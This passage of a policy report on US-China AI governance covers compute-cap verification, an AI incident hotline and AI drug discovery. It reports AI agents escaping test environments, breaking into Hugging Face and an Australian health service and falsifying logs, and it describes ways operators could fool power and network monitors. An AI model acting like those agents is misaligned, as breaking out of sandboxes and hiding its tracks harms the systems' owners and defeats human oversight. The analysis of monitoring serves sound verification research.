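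The harder problem is trusting the chips. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can usually defeat its security, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules. The method also requires access to a company's most valuable secrets, its training data and the model itself. The computers that rerun the training would therefore have to sit in a building that both sides guard and send out only a short answer, such as whether the record matched. Nobody has built the whole system, but the engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that reruns work from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

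Separate devices could monitor the chips from outside. One such device, a network tap, records data as it passes between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, as evidence for checking the owner's account. This would not reveal a hidden data centre, and a tap on the outside line misses much of what happens between the chips. Taps between individual chips would record far more, but Baker and colleagues find that the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips. Taps can also be used for spying, so each side would want to study the design and take random samples apart.

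A power sensor reveals less about a company's work than a network tap does. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program trained on the current pattern of permitted work, such as answering users' questions, flagged anything that didn't match. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

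The result is impressive for a single chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. The operator can also corrupt the sample of permitted work that the monitor learns from. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the sample of about 28 minutes used to set the alarm, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

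Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. Some calculations use less energy than others, so an operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the rest for something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings were consistent with hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to evade detection hid at least 41 per cent. With the strictest additional checks, which included rerunning the declared work, the most an operator could hide fell to about 6 per cent.

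### Inspectors and insiders

On-site inspection is possible now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Inspectors can count chips, examine seals and look for hidden rooms, much as nuclear inspectors do. Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties. But inspections take a lot of labour and are not continuous, so an operator could start a forbidden run after the inspectors left. Inspectors from a rival country would also learn how a data centre is laid out and protected.

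Employees may notice violations that inspectors miss. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, and many of them would probably have known about a secret training run of that size. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see what their employer has declared, having them meet regularly with inspectors, and paying them for reporting violations. These measures need no new technology. The two governments could agree in advance which questions inspectors may ask, to keep unrelated secrets from leaking.

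A government could evade checks that rely on whistleblowers by using a few loyal people and watching them closely. As AI agents do more of the engineering, fewer humans will know what is happening. Whistleblower protection would also be hard to guarantee in either country, since an employee who told a foreign inspector about a secret state project might be prosecuted as a spy. Intelligence agencies can look for the same evidence without permission, and IFP expects them to play a large part in any agreement reached before the technical tools are ready.

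### A cap on training compute

Suppose both countries agree to a limit on the number of operations in any training run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. The H200, which Washington allows Nvidia to sell to China, is about as fast at calculation. Real training runs use only part of that speed, so assume 40 per cent, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so in 100 days one chip does:

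4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing the cap by this number gives the number of chips that would reach it in 100 days:

| Cap (operations) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | How hard to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | Easy; they fit in three shipping containers |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | Fairly easy; too small for satellites to find reliably |
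| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | Very hard; they use as much electricity as about 240,000 American homes |

Campaigners have proposed all three caps. The lowest is in MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). About 750 chips, the number that triggers the new American licensing rule, would reach that cap in 39 days. The draft treaty would therefore monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which would take about five years to reach the cap. But 17 chips could be in almost any office building, so inspectors would depend on chip tracking and informants.

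A cap of 10²⁷ is much easier to check, but it would allow a run about fifty times the usual estimate for GPT-4. A cheat could also use fewer chips by training for longer. About 79,000 H100s would reach the cap in a year, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one near the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast as the H100, so a cheat would need fewer of them. A developer could also spread a run over several smaller sites.

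The cheat might instead use a data centre that inspectors already know about. If the 6 per cent margin from the A100 tests held for a site with 300,000 H100s, an operator could hide enough work there to pass a cap of 10²⁵ in under a week, but would need almost two years to pass a cap of 10²⁷. Imprecise instruments are therefore nearly useless for enforcing a low cap, though they are good enough for a high one.

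Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap over time. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 290,000 chips today would take about 36,000 in three years and 9,000 in five, roughly the size at which satellites stop being a reliable way to find sites. If the amount halved every six months, the drop to 9,000 would take two and a half years. The two governments could lower the cap to keep up, but would then have to search for smaller and smaller sites. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely. But it could let governments understand the newest models and prepare defences before other developers catch up.

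### Inspection and secrecy

The main objection to verification is that neither state would accept the intrusion. IFP says that a reliable agreement made today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It adds that none of the verification technology is mature and that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on it.

China's rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms but do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside laboratories, Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Beijing is unlikely to give Americans access that it has not given independent Chinese evaluators. Washington would be just as reluctant to give Chinese inspectors access to Anthropic's models, since it already accuses Chinese companies of stealing American technology. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists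 access, verification and security among the worries that could disrupt the new dialogue.

Cryptography can partly solve this problem. According to Lawfare, one side can run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is genuine while showing the other side only the result. Some recent Nvidia chips have a version of this called confidential computing, which Britain's AI Security Institute has used in a trial with Anthropic. The technology works at a limited scale for less sensitive data, but using it for a frontier model would require much more investment. Beijing would also have to trust security features designed by an American company. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a simpler monitoring computer attached to each chip, which might be easier for both sides to build and inspect together.

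The other answer is that checks do not have to be perfect. Suppose satellites, informants and intelligence agencies each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden data centre. If the chances are independent, at least one will expose it 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³). The figure would be lower if the same precaution defeated more than one method. Strict vetting of staff, for example, might defeat both informants and spies.

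How much certainty a government needs depends on what a cheat could gain before anyone noticed. A site for 290,000 chips takes a long time to build, so the other side would probably see it before training began and could respond. Partial checks may therefore be enough for a high cap, but they would not be enough for a cap of 10²⁴, because a cheat could finish a run in a few containers before any inspector had a reason to look.

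*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is more optimistic than IFP. It finds that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances, though some would need heavy investment first. The two assessments are compatible, because IFP describes what is ready now and the Oxford report describes what governments could build if they started well before they needed the tools.

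Some Chinese experts want to start work on verification. Dong argues that governments are wrong to try to restore trust before they cooperate, since Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections rather than trust. But Dong objects to safety standards written by American institutions around American products, and wants the two countries' scientists to design the checks jointly. In November 2026, Chinese and Western authors described three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that officials and companies would have to help test them.

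Small-scale testing of monitoring has begun without the two governments. The startup Lucid Computing runs racks of H100s on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes both failures and successes. This account comes from Amodo, which sells similar engineering and stands to benefit if the field grows. IFP proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements about their own small clusters and win prizes for cheating without being caught.

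Washington and Beijing could jointly test whether each can detect AI training that the other is trying to hide. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites to compare their methods. For AI, each country could set up a few racks of older chips, run unimportant work on them and let the other side look for hidden training. The exercise would put no frontier model at risk and would not require either government to accept a cap. It would show how well the instruments work against a determined opponent, but not whether either country had an undeclared data centre elsewhere.

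## Would a channel for AI incidents be used in a crisis?

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 only requires one side to send a warning and the other to answer. It involves no inspectors and doesn't limit either country's models. The two countries have had crisis lines since 1998, but Chinese officials have often left them unanswered, so getting the new channel used will be harder than setting it up.

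### What the two governments have published

Each government gave the channel one sentence in its list of summit results. Bessent added in November that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Neither government has set a deadline more exact than "promptly".

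Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters, reports that the channel is meant to let one government warn the other of a rogue AI operating anywhere in the world, or explain that an autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack. Yang (2026) writes in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the channel is for now just an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff.

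One advantage of that arrangement is that a vice premier can speak with more authority than a duty officer. But neither man can interpret a server log, and a warning sent from Washington at 3 p.m. in winter reaches Beijing at 4 a.m. Bessent and He also run the trade talks, so a tariff dispute could make the channel harder to use when it was needed.

There has been little visible progress since. Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) ("Xi asks for US cooperation to keep AI under human control") reported that details of the channel were due for discussion in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither Chinese readout of the meeting mentions the channel, and as of 5 December neither government had announced that it was working. The two militaries, meanwhile, discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and maritime safety in Shanghai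 from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), which does not mention AI as a subject.

### From detection to reply

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) proposed either a new hotline or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. Ruhl imagines an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The American military would want to tell the Chinese quickly that nobody had ordered the drone's actions.

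Ruhl's proposal is modeled on a 1971 agreement under which Washington and Moscow told each other about nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. An AI version could include notice of large training runs and new AI weapons. Those notices would be a poor place to start, because they would reveal some of what each government most wants to hide.

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, worked out more of the details after the Beijing summit in May 2026. They find four faults in the existing lines:

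- **Speed.** Diplomatic cables and conventional hotlines may be too slow for an AI incident.
- **Expertise.** The people who answer cannot judge what a technical report means.
- **Protocols.** The two governments share no definitions or procedures for AI incidents.
- **Resilience.** Beijing tends to stop using the lines when relations are bad.

One proposal is for a voluntary channel between civilian agencies that would carry only technical facts. The State Department could run the American end with help from CAISI, the federal testing centre, and China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, its main AI regulator. Neither side would use the channel to assign blame, and they would handle deliberate attacks by either state elsewhere.

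Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add regular meetings and a joint review after each incident. Combining these proposals, a warning might travel like this:

1. A developer finds that one of its agents has left its test environment, and tells its own government.
2. Technical officials decide whether the event is serious enough to report abroad.
3. They send a short message in an agreed format, saying which networks the agent has reached, whether it is still active and how to block it.
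4. A duty officer on the other side confirms receipt at once, without commenting.
5. Engineers there search their own networks and send back questions or findings.
6. Once the agent is contained, both sides review what happened.

The fourth step addresses Chinese officials' reluctance to talk early in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland (2026) explain in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. A junior official who spoke too soon could face charges of foreign influence. Ruhl suggests that a text-based line would let that official confirm receipt of a message without committing the government to anything.

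The first step in using a channel would be for a company to tell its own government about an incident. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"). Some states have passed such laws, but two federal bills have stalled in Congress. The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September does not require them to notify regulators either. A government body called the Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system but has no power to impose one. The Chinese government has ample power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among at least four agencies, so one ministry could have a developer's report while another answered the Americans.

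### The calls China did not answer

Freeman and McFarland describe most of the known attempts to use a crisis line or similar contact. The 2009 case comes from Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

| Year | Crisis | Who called | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton | Jiang Zemin refused the call for several days |
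| 2001 | Collision of an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter | The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher | The foreign ministry answered after 12 hours |
| 2009 | Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance ship | US military | The phone "just rang"; the two sides talked about 24 hours later |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | US Navy, by radio | The ship acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
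| 2020 | Chinese fear of an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley | His Chinese counterpart took the call |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Milley | They could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | American shooting down of a Chinese balloon | Austin | The defence minister, Wei Fenghe, declined to talk |

In the balloon case, Austin called within hours after an American fighter shot down the balloon. China's defence ministry said it had refused the call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". Under the 2008 agreement that set up the military line, one side requests a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, though they can talk immediately. David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings, but that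 when the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and nothing happened.

Freeman and McFarland trace this to a different idea of what a hotline is for. Many Chinese strategists think a hotline encourages the United States to take risks near China, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Some also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve or gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call could spoil.

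In 2020, by contrast, Chinese commanders feared an attack and wanted to hear from Milley. He reportedly promised to call ahead if the United States was going to attack. Unofficial contacts also helped by passing Chinese worries to the Pentagon beforehand. If American AI agents were loose in a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing would have a similar reason to read the message. A call from Washington to ask why AI agents on Chinese servers were attacking an American bank would be more like the calls that China ignored.

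China did not start the contact in any of these seven cases. The list may leave out successes that were kept quiet, because it comes from American accounts and most crisis communications are classified. But based on China's handling of COVID-19, Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests that Beijing would respond to a major AI incident by closing itself off rather than sharing what it knew. It may be harder to get a warning from China than to get China to read an American one.

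Regular meetings don't guarantee that a channel will stay open. Godek and Elmgren's model is the maritime safety talks that the two militaries have held under a 1998 agreement. Those talks stopped in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. If an AI channel stopped for 20 months, several generations of models would be released in that time. This is a good reason to keep the channel out of military control, as Elmgren and Koh advise.

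### Why the Moscow line worked better

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. The Soviet ambassador had been sending telegrams by a messenger, who he hoped would go straight to the Western Union office. The new line carried text, which gave each side time to read carefully before replying. The two governments used it dozens of times, including during the Six-Day War of 1967.

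Each superpower feared a surprise attack by the other, so both wanted the line to work. The Chinese scholar Hu Bo, cited by Freeman and McFarland, argues that the United States and China are less evenly matched, which makes it harder for China to be open. The fear may be more equal with AI, since an escaped agent could damage either country no matter who built it. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Elmgren and Koh think that if both governments want the channel for their own protection, neither can easily demand concessions for joining it.

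Yang rejects the nuclear comparison. A few states own nuclear weapons and keep them in known places, whereas AI models spread more like a pathogen. By September 2026, Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use models from many companies. An incident could begin with a customer in a third country, and both governments might be unaware of it. In that case, neither could use a hotline to warn the other.

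### The OpenAI agents as a test case

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health data service before the channel existed, so neither government owed the other a warning. In the Australian case, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its model had reached records tied to individual patients. The two incidents are still a useful test of where to set the threshold, because people have suggested very different ones:

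| What would require a warning | Hugging Face | Australian service |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets into computers in the US or China without permission (Triolo) | Yes | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | No |
| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Doubtful | No |
| A rogue AI anywhere in the world (Tom's Hardware) | Yes | Yes |

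A strict reporting threshold would have kept both incidents off the channel, although they are the best-known cases of what the channel is for. A loose threshold could produce so many warnings that officials stopped reading them. The two governments could use both thresholds, sending an urgent alert when an agent is still active in the other country and reporting everything else routinely, perhaps monthly.

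OpenAI and Hugging Face would have known first. Washington depended on one of them to tell it, and Beijing would have had to wait for Washington or the news. That did little harm here, because no one has reported that the agents reached Chinese systems.

Suppose the nearly 700 agents had entered a Shanghai hospital's network instead. Chinese defenders would see hundreds of intruders arriving from American servers and falsifying logs, much as a state's hackers might. A warning would need to reach Beijing before it decided who was responsible. A sensible rule might allow one hour for the warning after the developer confirms that an agent has escaped, even if most facts are still missing. The hour could not start at the break-in, because falsified logs might hide the break-in for days.

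The old delays would be far too long. If each of 700 agents tried one new computer an hour, together they would try 8,400 in the 12 hours that Prueher waited in 2001, and 33,600 in the 48 hours allowed on the military line.

Each side would fear revealing too much. An American warning could disclose what an unreleased model can do, or an unpatched software flaw. A Chinese reply could reveal which networks were vulnerable and how long the defenders took to notice. The first message could avoid most of this by giving only the affected addresses, a way to block the agents and a statement that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

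Beijing might not believe that statement. Chinese leaders already suspect that Americans use hotlines to talk their way out of trouble, and a government caught hacking could blame a runaway AI. Instructions for blocking the agents would make the warning more credible, because a government that was spying would have to give up its own access to support the lie. However, it could give up only part of that access.

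### Reasons to warn and reasons to stay silent

A developer that reports an accident embarrasses itself and may help people sue it. Congress could reduce the legal risk by barring plaintiffs from using the report as evidence, while still letting them prove the harm in other ways.

Governments have their own reasons not to report an incident. If escaped American AI agents had gained access to a Chinese ministry's systems, American spies might want to keep that access. If Chinese defenders caught the agents, they might prefer to watch them quietly and learn how the newest American model works.

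The main reason to warn the other side is that it may find out anyway, and will then assume the worst. Suppose that admitting an accident causes a government 1 unit of trouble and getting caught hiding it causes 5. Silence is then better only if the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent. A hospital would soon notice if agents shut it down, so a government would have good reason to report that. It would have less reason to report an agent that nearly escaped from a laboratory, because that would probably stay secret, although a report might help the other country prevent the same accident. A government also has more reason to warn when it needs help, for example to shut down copies of an agent running on servers in the other country.

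The channel is therefore most likely to carry a warning about an ongoing accident that the victim is about to discover. It is much less likely to carry news of a near miss or an admission that Beijing thinks it can avoid making.

Washington could test the channel now by sending Beijing a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, much of which is already public. Beijing could respond with its own account of how Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British test environment in August. Chinese staff have answered test calls before, but a reply containing an engineer's questions would be much better evidence that the channel would work in a crisis.

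## Drug discovery as a field for cooperation

Alongside the incident channel, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to discuss the benefits of AI, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) ("The United States and China are creating a direct communication channel for AI incidents"). New medicines are one of the clearest benefits, and American and Chinese companies already work together to find them.

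### How AI helps to find a drug

The search for a drug usually starts with a target, most often a protein whose activity helps to cause a disease. AI programs search patients' genetic data and published research for proteins that seem important in the disease and that a drug could block. Other programs design molecules that should bind to the target, and others predict how each molecule would behave in the body, such as whether it would damage the liver. Chemists then make and test only the most promising molecules.

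Insilico Medicine (2026), which designs drugs with AI, says it makes only 60 to 200 molecules per project and takes 12 to 18 months to choose one for further development, compared with the usual two and a half to four years.

AI can also help plan trials. In *How China's AI-driven collaborations are reshaping global pharma*, Eric Tse, who runs the Chinese drugmaker SBP Group, describes programs that improve trial designs, find suitable patients and check data as it arrives. He adds that AI-designed drugs do markedly better in early trials, but gives no figures.

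AI cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year. If AI produces more drug candidates, companies will need more hospitals and volunteers to test them, and China has plenty of both. In *The Chinese Biopharma Landscape*, Zercher (2026) cites an industry estimate that a company saves 12 to 18 months by starting its first human trial in China instead of the United States. Chinese applications to test innovative drugs in people rose from 688 in 2019 to 2,298 in 2023. Tse also lists low costs and quick development among China's strengths.

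The United States contributes publicly funded basic science, a great deal of private capital and the world's most valuable drug market. Its large drug companies know how to run late-stage trials in many countries and get medicines approved.

These roles are changing. Chinese organisations filed about six times as many generative AI patents as American ones between 2014 and 2023, Zercher reports, though patent counts are a weak measure of quality. Chinese drugs are also getting more expensive to license. The average upfront payment in deals between Western and Chinese companies rose from $52 million in 2022 to $172 million in 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *After 230% deal size explosion, China is no longer the 'bargain basement'* (2026).

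### What the licensing figures count

In a typical licensing deal, a Chinese company develops a possible drug and a foreign company buys the right to finish developing it and sell it outside China. Estimates of China's share of world drug licensing vary from 30 to 69 per cent, mainly because they measure different things.

The trade publication BioWorld gives the lowest figure in Sami (2025), *China-made products account for 30% of global deals in 2025*. The article also cites an estimate by the bank Jefferies. Axios' *China pharma deals threaten U.S. biotech* quotes a forecast by the data firm Evaluate. In *Biopharma M&A*, Gores and House (2026) count only what the largest drug companies licensed.

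The highest figure comes from combining two sources. Zhang (2026), in *China AI drug-design deals swell as US scrutiny mounts*, reports that the bank HSBC counted $93 billion of Chinese licensing deals in the first five months of 2026. Lanier (2026), in *China partnerships drive biopharma’s biggest deal month since 2023*, puts all biopharma deals in those months at $135 billion.

| China's share | What it measures | Period | Source |
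|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Global deals | 2025 | Sami |
| 32% | Global deals, as Jefferies counts them | First half of 2025 | Sami |
| Almost 40% | All licensing deals (forecast) | 2025 | Axios |
| 40% | Drugs that the largest companies licensed from others | 2025 | Gores and House |
| About 69% | Stated value of Chinese deals divided by stated value of all deals | January to May 2026 | Zhang; Lanier |

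The 69 per cent figure is the least reliable because HSBC and BioWorld may not count the same deals. It is also a share of money, so a few huge contracts can raise it a lot.

Buyers have paid little of that money. Valencia, in *China’s Out-Licensing Deals Bear Fruit in 2025*, puts the stated value of that year's deals at $135.7 billion, of which buyers paid $7.0 billion, or about 5 per cent, upfront. They owe the rest only if the drugs pass trials, win approval and sell well, and most experimental drugs fail.

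These figures also include China's trade with countries other than the United States. One of the largest deals of 2026, worth up to $18.5 billion, was between China's CSPC and Britain's AstraZeneca. That equals about a fifth of the $92 billion that Gores and House count for Chinese drugs in the first half of the year.

The $92 billion total excludes partnerships that focus on AI, so the boom is large even without them. In March 2026 the American company Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion, including $115 million upfront, according to China Daily's *Sino-US firms team up to advance drug research* (2026). At the end of June, METiS TechBio, which works in both countries, licensed an AI-designed cancer drug to the American-backed Boulevard Bio for $20 million upfront and up to $1.6 billion more. Together the two deals equal less than 5 per cent of the $92 billion.

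There were other AI deals, and scientists may have used AI to help develop the drugs that Gores and House did count. But much of what China sells is not known for AI. Zercher lists 57 licensing deals from 2025 by type, and 31 of them were for antibodies and closely related drugs, a field in which Chinese companies have spent years building expertise and manufacturing capacity.

### Rentosertib, from computer to patient

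Insilico's drug rentosertib is the best test so far of what AI can add to drug discovery. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and the approved drugs slow the decline without reversing it.

Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, explain how the company found it:

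1. An AI system called PandaOmics combined gene data from patients' tissue with maps of how proteins interact and the text of papers, grants and trial records. The developers had tested the system by giving it only older data and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies later took up.
2. The researchers limited the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and filtered for targets that were new and that a small molecule could reach. A kinase called TNIK came first.
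3. A second system, Chemistry42, designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Other scientists had already published the protein's structure.
4. The first molecules bound strongly to TNIK, but laboratory tests showed that the liver would break them down too fast and that they dissolved poorly. Further redesign produced rentosertib.

This took about 18 months from choosing the target to choosing the drug. Peking Union Medical College Hospital, which led the later trial in patients, says in *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) that AI drove the whole process. That overstates AI's role, because people chose the disease, the family of proteins and the pocket, and experiments exposed the faults in the first designs. Cancer researchers had also studied TNIK for years. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* concludes more modestly that the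 project supports using AI to pick targets and improve molecules when scientists already understand the protein well.

Insilico staff in Shanghai, Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi, New York and Montreal helped write the paper, as did academics in China, Germany and the United States. The company tested the drug on healthy people in Australia, New Zealand and China. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and it announced its latest trial from Cambridge, Massachusetts. A law that treats "Chinese" and "American" companies differently will be hard to apply to a company like this.

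The first trial in patients took place at 22 sites in China. Doctors randomly assigned 71 people to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting which. About half the patients also took one of the approved drugs. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, and the most frequent were diarrhoea and abnormal liver tests.

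The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. According to *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20.3 millilitres (−116.1 to 75.6).

The gap of about 119 millilitres is encouraging but uncertain. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range of slightly below zero to about 245 millilitres for the true difference, so the trial can't rule out that the drug has no effect on breathing. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that lasts years.

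In July 2026 Insilico announced a phase III trial, the large final test before a company asks for approval. The company plans to enrol 320 patients and compare rentosertib with a placebo for 52 weeks, with three Chinese doctors leading the trial. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* notes that the company skipped phase IIb in China, the stage in which researchers usually settle the dose. This saves time but makes the final trial riskier. Results cannot come before the second half of 2027.

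All this evidence about patients comes from China. Insilico argues that its trial participants resembled patients elsewhere, such as those in a British study, but a separate American trial would be a better check. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* gives the American trial's planned size as 60 adults. That trial was enrolling patients when Insilico published the Chinese results in 2025, and the company's phase III announcement relies on those results.

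### Company deals, joint research and government programmes

Cooperation in medicine includes company deals, joint research and government programmes, and company deals are by far the most developed. Some are simple sales, such as Boulevard Bio's purchase of a licence from METiS to make and sell a cancer drug worldwide. Others require the companies to work together. In October 2026, METiS and Lilly agreed to develop lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty carriers that take a drug to the right cells. METiS supplies the AI that designs the fats, and Lilly supplies its experience of turning research into medicines.

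An agreement between the American company Bristol Myers Squibb and China's Hengrui covers 13 projects, according to Mondaq: four from each company and five that the two are to discover jointly. Hengrui will run the early trials.

Universities and hospitals in the two countries also do joint research. Ren and colleagues' paper, for example, has authors from Fudan University in Shanghai and the University of Chicago. But shared authorship does not show how much data or knowledge crossed the border, and American funding agencies are tightening their rules on such partnerships.

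Government programmes are the weakest of the three. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 agreement on science and technology for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. They have announced no joint programme to discover drugs with AI.

No government or prominent expert appears to have proposed adding drug discovery to the AI talks. The closest suggestions are Sun Chenghao's idea that the two countries use AI together to forecast epidemics and Xi's mention of infectious disease at Busan. Most proposals for the talks are about AI's dangers, perhaps because companies already pursue its benefits without help.

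A government programme would be most useful where companies have little reason to act. It could fund new antibiotics, which earn little because doctors try to use them sparingly, or drugs for diseases found mainly in poor countries. The two governments could also agree on when each will accept data from trials done in the other country. Tse names poor mutual recognition of trial data as a continuing obstacle, and no company can remove it.

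### The case against

Critics' most practical worry is dependence on Chinese manufacturers. In a 2024 trade association survey of 124 biotech companies, 79 per cent had at least one contract or product agreement with a Chinese manufacturer, according to Zercher. If Beijing stopped those manufacturers from serving American customers, as it once stopped mineral exports, trials could halt while the customers looked for other suppliers.

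A second worry is patients' data. Unlike a password, a genome can't be changed after it is stolen, and it also reveals information about relatives. Large sets of genetic and medical records are valuable for training AI, so a Chinese laboratory that tests American samples could gain material for a competing product. Chinese law also obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services, so their promises of confidentiality are harder to rely on.

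The Chinese state has supported biotechnology since the 1980s. In February 2026, the US International Trade Commission opened an inquiry into whether subsidies and pricing give Chinese companies an unfair advantage. But ordinary industrial support does not make a company an arm of the military, and American rules are most convincing when they distinguish between such support and military ties.

The last objection is that the United States will lose its drug industry. If a drug from Hengrui costs less than one from a new laboratory in Boston, investors may stop funding the laboratory. The American company Kailera raised $625 million on the stock market in April 2026 with obesity drugs it had licensed from Hengrui. Andrei Iancu, a senior official in Trump's first administration, told Axios that China leads or is close to leading on every measure in biotechnology and several other fields.

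But Americans also stand to gain from Kailera, since its investors may profit and its patients may get a better drug. Some of the damage also comes from within the United States. Axios reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Institutes of Health by 40 per cent. The agency funds much of the early research that new companies rely on, and blocking Chinese drugs would not replace that money.

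### Rules in both countries

Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act in December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. The act bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from any "biotechnology company of concern", contracting with others that use such a company's products, or letting grant money pay for those products. An American laboratory could lose a federal grant if it planned to spend the money on a listed company's gene sequencer.

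Early versions of the bill named five companies, including the contract manufacturer WuXi AppTec and the sequencing company BGI. The final law names none and instead covers companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and others that the White House budget office will identify. The office's first list is due on 18 December 2026, and the full rules may not apply until about June 2028. The law does not restrict licensing, so Lilly can still license a drug from a Chinese company.

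Greenberg Traurig's *2 Tracks, 1 Enterprise Strategy*, a law firm's guide from August 2026, describes the other main measures:

| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Data Security Program | In force | Restricts Chinese access to Americans' genetic data and to samples that contain it; exempts some clinical trials |
| Biotech Investment National Security Act (BINSA) | Bills of June and August 2026 | Would let the Treasury review licensing deals, joint ventures and investments with Chinese biotech companies |
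| Patent bills | Introduced in 2026 | Would deny American patents to certain foreign parties or make inventors disclose ties to them |
| House report on the drug regulator's budget | Not law | Would limit the use of Chinese trial data in applications to start American trials |
| China's genetic resource rules | In force | Restrict foreigners' access to Chinese samples and genetic data |
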